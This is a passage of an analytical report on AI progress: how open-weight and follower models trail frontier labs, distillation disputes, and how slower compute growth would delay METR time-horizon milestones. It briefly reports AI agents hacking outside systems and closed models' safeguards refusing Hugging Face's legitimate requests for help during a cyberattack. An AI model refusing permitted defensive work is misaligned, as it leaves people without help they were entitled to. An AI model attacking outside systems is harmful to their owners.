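This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept many of their methods secret, which widens their advantage. But smaller developers can pay to use a leader's model, download released weights or, in a few cases, steal unreleased ones.

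The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved accuracy little since. But competition can preserve the value of even a small lead. In automated trading, for example, a slightly faster program can take most of the profit.

### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

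Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage eventually shrinks without a sudden ceiling. They start from a version of the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a model's error in predicting the next token to its training compute in FLOP:

prediction error = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^−0.155

No model can remove the 1.7, because human text is never fully predictable. In their example, a leader and a follower each start with a $1,000 training run. Better chips and algorithms multiply both developers' effective compute by 3.9 each year (1.4 × 2.8), and the leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year. Their formula gives these avoidable errors, meaning the part above 1.7:

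| Years | Leader's spending ÷ follower's | Follower's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the leader's spending advantage keeps growing. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. People who only use models catch up sooner. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, they can run a model ten times as large for the same money, and such a model would normally take a hundred times as much compute to train.

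The argument assumes that followers get every efficiency improvement as soon as leaders do, and that prediction error on a fixed body of human text is a good guide to usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that the result holds for reinforcement learning and generated data, which can teach models skills that human text does not contain. In their own data on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models costing $0.50–1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best models, but the gap for small models with about 7 billion parameters was steady or growing.

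A follow-up by the same group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, shows that the answer depends on the measure. If a score has a maximum, like the share of questions a model gets right, the gap must eventually close. It need not close on an unlimited measure such as METR's time horizon. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed,

50% time horizon, in steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

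Suppose the leader's agent fails on 0.1% of steps and the follower's on 0.2%. On a ten-step task they succeed 99% and 98% of the time, and few users would notice the difference. But the leader's agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, while the follower's has an even chance at only about 350. If both error rates fall tenfold, the gap in success rates on the ten-step task shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, but the gap in the length of task each agent can finish half the time grows from about 350 steps to 3,500.

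Cheap models should therefore become good enough for short, well-defined jobs, just as chess programs on cheap phones can already beat world champions. Companies that want agents for longer and longer projects would still pay for frontier models.

Models can also become good enough for some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A stronger model would add little for an attacker with that goal. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents.

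### How followers save on compute

Followers can reach similar capability to the leaders with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150 with about 11 times as much compute, though that compute figure is speculative.

Part of a follower's saving comes from already knowing what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final runs with their total R&D compute spending. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent about $9.40 on experiments, generated data and models it never released. A follower that could skip all of that other work would need only about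 a tenth of what OpenAI spent, even without better chips or algorithms.

Followers skip only some of the experiments. For every dollar spent on final training runs, Z.ai still spent about $7.10 on other R&D compute, and MiniMax about $3.40. If copying removed most of the need for experiments, both companies should have put a much larger share of their R&D compute spending into final runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax partly fits that prediction, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

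Ideas spread when researchers change jobs, read papers or learn that something is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their weights and methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore argues that copying alone probably could not make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

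Distillation helps followers more. A company sends many prompts to a stronger model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model can then learn to reason or code well with less trial and error. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller Qwen models took only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude, which may have provided 100 billion tokens.

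The results depend on the skill and the size of the smaller model:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

Distillation into a small model preserved performance on MATH problems much better than performance on GPQA's doctoral-level science questions. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. The follower must also do its own reinforcement learning to reason well in new settings.

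### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling models without permission. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Epoch AI reports. In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

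Developers who object to distillation accuse rivals of breaking their terms of service rather than infringing copyright, because legal opinion is divided on whether copyright covers a model's weights, according to @IT. Distillation alone probably does not explain how close Chinese models have come to the frontier, because Epoch AI estimates that it would make up for only part of a tenfold difference in compute.

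### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models used to trail closed models by more than a year. According to the scores in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

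The most recent comparison is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The table sets Kimi's figure beside estimates from Epoch AI, the forum post and Mozilla:

| Measure | Period | Lag of best open-weight models |
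|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| METR time horizons, Mozilla's estimate | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's comparison | December 2026 | 3 months |

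These figures do not establish a trend, because each uses different tests and a different definition of catching up. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points on the ECI, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months of progress, not four. The method probably explains part of the difference. For each day, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better than the best open-weight one, so an open-weight model can count as level with a closed model that scores somewhat higher.

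Mozilla found that open-weight models' time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. If both trends continued, open-weight models would take the lead in about 11 months. That is hard to believe, since METR later estimated that frontier models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Mozilla also promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

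Even a constant lag leaves a large difference on long tasks. If the best closed model has a time horizon of 27 hours and doubles it every 3.6 months, a model four months behind has a horizon of about 12.5 hours. A year later, both horizons would be about ten times as long, and the gap between them would have grown from about 14 hours to over 140.

### Why the practical gap may be larger

The lag in the forum post is longer on private tests, which is one reason for caution. Developers can train on public test questions or very similar material, which may raise their models' scores more than it improves the models' other work. Distillation can make this worse if a company chooses prompts that resemble well-known tests.

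Rankings also change with the kind of work. According to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, Kimi K3 ranked third on the coding test SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the Vals Index v2, which is closer to practical work with agents. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also gain an advantage by training on feedback from their many users.

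Most published comparisons use the largest open-weight models, running on a cloud company's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. These gaps are the relevant ones for a hospital or small company that wants to keep its data on its own machines.

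Many customers do not need the best model. RedMonk suggests that between April and July 2026, open-weight models reached the level of closed models from November 2025 and became good enough for much practical work. That implies open-weight models lag closed ones by five to eight months.

Eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had open weights. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter in mid-2025. Large companies are also more likely to use closed models (73%) than open ones (57%), according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. One reason is that a company running its own model must also manage the hardware, security and updates.

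### What could keep the frontier out of reach

A shortage of chips for inference limits every kind of access. Someone who downloads free weights must still buy or rent the hardware to run them, and rental prices rose in 2026. Prices for frontier models have not yet risen generally. Google planned to double the introductory price of Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of November, but Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. If demand keeps growing faster than capacity, developers will have to raise prices or limit use, and customers with small budgets would be the first to lose out.

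Safety rules also reserve some abilities for approved users. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than Fable 5.2, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. The two use the same underlying model and cost the same, so price does not decide access here. These restrictions can push legitimate users towards open-weight models. When the model-sharing company Hugging Face came under cyberattack, closed frontier models' safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's GLM instead, according to @IT.

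Open-weight releases depend on companies that can change their release policies. Alibaba launched its strongest model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing its weights. It had released a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max, but under a licence that restricts commercial use. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2, and Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. RedMonk finds that companies are taking longer to release weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

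Alibaba and Google can use open-weight models to attract cloud customers, and Nvidia can use them to sell chips. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no comparable business to pay for training, although the Chinese government supports them, including through an $8 billion fund. If training costs keep rising and investors want revenue, the strongest Chinese models could stay closed even if their developers don't fall further behind.

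Politics could restrict access too. An American ban on Chinese models would remove most of the best open-weight options from the United States. By the weekend after the White House raised the idea, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found that some American organisations already avoid Chinese models for compliance or branding reasons.

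Published comparisons leave out models that developers use only internally. If a leader has a new model for three months before releasing it, an open-weight developer four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the leader's internal frontier. The leader can use those three months to speed up its own research, and competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query.

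## What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

If compute growth slows towards the end of the decade, the effect on capabilities will depend on how much of their recent progress came from compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the most explicit estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's. Because these growth rates are exponential, halving a rate of fivefold a year gives about 2.2-fold, not 2.5-fold.

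### From compute to time horizons

Their theory starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon is some function F of effective compute:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

The second is a standard economic model of research, applied to algorithms:

rate of improvement in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × experiment compute^λ

λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If developers ran the same number of experiments every year, efficiency would grow by a smaller percentage each year. If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency soon settles into steady growth too, at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Combining the two equations gives

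horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + λ/β × growth in experiment compute)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If developers keep dividing their R&D compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, and

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If compute is the only research input, these estimates imply that ten times as much R&D compute makes the horizon about eight times as long.

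The result holds only if γ stays constant. To check whether it had, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly steady, nearly equal rates. If γ had changed, one of those rates would have changed too. But research staff also grew over those years, so the steady trends alone are not enough to establish that compute caused the time horizon to grow.

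### A test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

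The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude in compute. After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest short of data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, while a curve with diminishing returns explained 97%.

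Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it rests on only two families. Both date from before reasoning models became common. The test also covers only the first equation, so it cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, which is the more disputed half of the theory.

The time horizon may also be an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 probably had horizons of minutes, so the test may exaggerate how much extra compute lengthens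 horizons that are already measured in hours.

The same data give an estimate of algorithmic progress. If the horizon doubles every seven months and γ is 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. After accounting for growth in training compute, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A month-long horizon in 2033 instead of 2029

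Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the trend suggests.

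The delay is longer at 80% because models would reach that milestone later anyway, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown:

delay = time from the slowdown to the original date × (old growth rate ÷ new growth rate − 1)

If growth fell to 30% of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due in mid-2029 would come 3.5 years late, and one due at the start of 2031 would come seven years late.

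Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curve that bends downwards, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. But they assumed that slower compute growth affects models immediately. Developers need months to turn new chips into better algorithms and finished models, so the effect would come later.

### Research labour, inference and new spending plans

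The theory assumes that compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so it rules out acceleration through software alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and find that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes OpenAI's research labour grows 1.6-fold a year, as its staff does. With the same figures, labour growth of nearly sevenfold a year would fully offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold.

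AI agents might add that much labour. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month. OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If only compute limited their research, they would have no reason to trade so much of it for agents. In a formula like Greenblatt's, being willing to make either trade would imply a weight of about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. Compute would then be the more important input, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, but labour would also matter a lot.

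The slowdown also depends on how much AI progress comes from algorithms. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%. If half of algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, halving compute growth would slow overall progress by 30–35%.

Using more computation at inference could temporarily make up for slower training. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites a Redwood Research analysis that found AI costs about 3% as much as a person doing the same METR tasks. Users could therefore spend roughly 30 times as much computation on each important task before AI cost as much as a person. Wiblin expects this to produce a one-off gain, after which progress would return to its earlier rate. If chips were scarce, few users could use this much extra computation at once.

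OpenAI's computing commitments now total about $750 billion, compared with the $350 billion in computing costs reported in The Information's headline, though the commitments may cover a longer period. More money alone does not prevent the slowdown, because a steady horizon trend needs compute to keep multiplying. Anthropic's plans imply that its compute will only slightly more than double in 2028, so a slowdown around then still looks likely.

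### Whether compute explains the recent speed-up

Whitfill and colleagues fitted their theory to a time horizon that doubled about every seven months. METR now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, so the exponential growth rate has nearly doubled. *METR Time Horizons* takes from Whitfill and colleagues' work a range of 3- to 4-fold annual growth in R&D compute. For compute alone to explain the faster doubling, that growth would have had to rise to between 8- and 15-fold a year.

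OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, when horizons were already lengthening faster. Anthropic's compute bill has grown faster than that in 2026, but not all of the increase went to R&D. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration.

Most of the speed-up would have to come from better methods. With γ at 0.454, tenfold annual growth in the horizon requires effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency must grow about 32-fold. That is within MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold but well above Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold.

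Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of such a burst. *METR Time Horizons* argues that it gave developers about two extra years of progress without faster growth in compute costs. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also support this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between must therefore have come from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

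Epoch AI found a similar pattern on WeirdML V2, the one measure where progress had not accelerated. Models take that test without outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real speed-up.

Model size may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Its Mythos model came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's calculation that, excluding this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Wiblin argued in July, based on only one later model, that progress had already returned to its old rate after Mythos, but METR has since added three unreleased models that continue the faster trend. Anthropic credits the original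 jump to human research, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, but has not published the details.

So horizon growth can diverge from compute growth for at least two years. That makes the theory less reliable for short-term forecasts, but progress could depend on compute again once reinforcement learning uses a large share of it.

### From 27 hours to a month of work

Suppose the best public models have a 50% horizon of 27 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours:

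log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon in 9–10 months. If compute growth halved immediately and the theory held, they would need about 19 months. If compute accounted for less of the progress, the same halving would cut the horizon's growth rate by 30–35%, and models would need about 14 months.

The starting time horizon is less certain than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current growth rate, a one-month horizon would then take 5 to 14 months to reach.

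Current growth could also be slower than a doubling every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Growth from five hours to 27 in a year means a doubling every 4.9 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but at that rate reaching a one-month horizon would take about 13 months.

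A slowdown would do more damage on work where AI has further to go. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks suggest a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. The table compares those tasks with METR's. Its last column uses the milder end of the forecast in *Slowdown After 2028*:

| Tasks and target horizon | Recent growth continues | Growth rate halves now | Growth rate falls to a third after 2028 |
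|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, one month | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2027 |
| METR's tasks, one year | October 2028 | August 2030 | October 2028 |
| OpenAI's tasks, one month | mid-2029 | end of 2031 | early 2030 |
| OpenAI's tasks, one year | late 2030 | end of 2034 | August 2034 |

If compute growth holds up until the end of 2028, models would reach both milestones on METR's tasks before the slowdown began. On OpenAI's research tasks, the slowdown would delay a one-year horizon by nearly four years. These dates come from extrapolating a few months of data over several years, so they are more an illustration of the effect's size than a forecast.

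AI is further behind at other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates a program through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Closing that gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 19 to 24 months at the current software rate. If the growth rate halved, it would take 38 to 48 months. A compute slowdown could therefore leave AI very strong at programming but years behind at work that is harder to train for.

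### Why other forecasters disagree

METR's figures do not yet show the return to seven-month doublings that *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 or 2027. The post also guessed that models would need horizons of about six months before they could double the pace of a company's research. METR found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic while public models had horizons of 27 hours. Anthropic's internal models have longer horizons than that, but probably not the 37 times longer needed to reach six months of work.

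*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone placed two years into the scenario would have taken about three. But in October 2026 METR found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, a milestone the scenario had placed in early 2027.

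Naam draws the opposite conclusion, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is growing much more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Both findings can be right, because AI that can't yet finish long tasks alone can still speed up research by doing many short ones. The scenario's later stages need AI to do nearly all the research, so Naam's evidence matters more for those stages than for the first doubling.

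*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. Much of the difference comes from the stricter standard. A one-month horizon on software tasks would not meet it, because a single occupation that AI could not master would be enough to delay it.

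Experience with giving AI whole jobs provides some support for later dates. Wiblin reports that the company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired staff and arranged the electricity supply, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people fail too, but the example shows how far a model can be from doing a job that involves many small decisions and slow feedback.

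The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and its members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. Forecasts from an earlier survey now look too low. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. A year later, METR estimated a doubling of the pace at Anthropic, using a different measure, with a tripling still possible.

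METR's report led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now considers superintelligence within one or two years much more likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says the AI Futures Project rates it higher.

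Wiblin, writing before METR's report, thought full automation of AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but could also take until the mid-2030s. How soon it happens depends largely on compute. He thinks a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might only double its rate of progress, because experiments would still need chips, or might increase it 10- or 20-fold. Compute growth after 2028 therefore matters to forecasters who expect progress only to double. If the speedup were much larger, the most important events would probably happen before compute growth slowed.

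### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments could also slow AI even if chips were plentiful. After AI agents hacked outside systems in 2026, Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. More than 1,350 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for international work on ways to manage the speed of development. Anthropic has since published proposals for legislation and taken some steps on its own, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

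If time horizons normally double every 3.6 months, a complete six-month stop would leave them about a third as long as they would otherwise have been. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, most of that loss would be temporary as long as companies kept installing chips during the pause. They would restart with more compute and easier ideas still to find, so efficiency would improve unusually fast until it caught up. A lasting slowdown would require slower growth in compute or continuing limits on how companies used compute.

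Limits on AI development need a metric. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a shared one, which would capture gains in pretraining efficiency that a cap on compute would miss. But perplexity leaves out gains from later training, so a cap set at GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over the following two and a half years.

Safety work can slow capabilities without a formal pause. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved to it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest IPO filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year. Anthropic's policy was to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by then, and it has not yet announced what it will do.

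A pause by only a few companies would also have a limited effect on the frontier. Moonshot was about three months behind the leaders in early December, so it could catch up with their public models during a six-month pause, though it would then have no stronger model to learn from.
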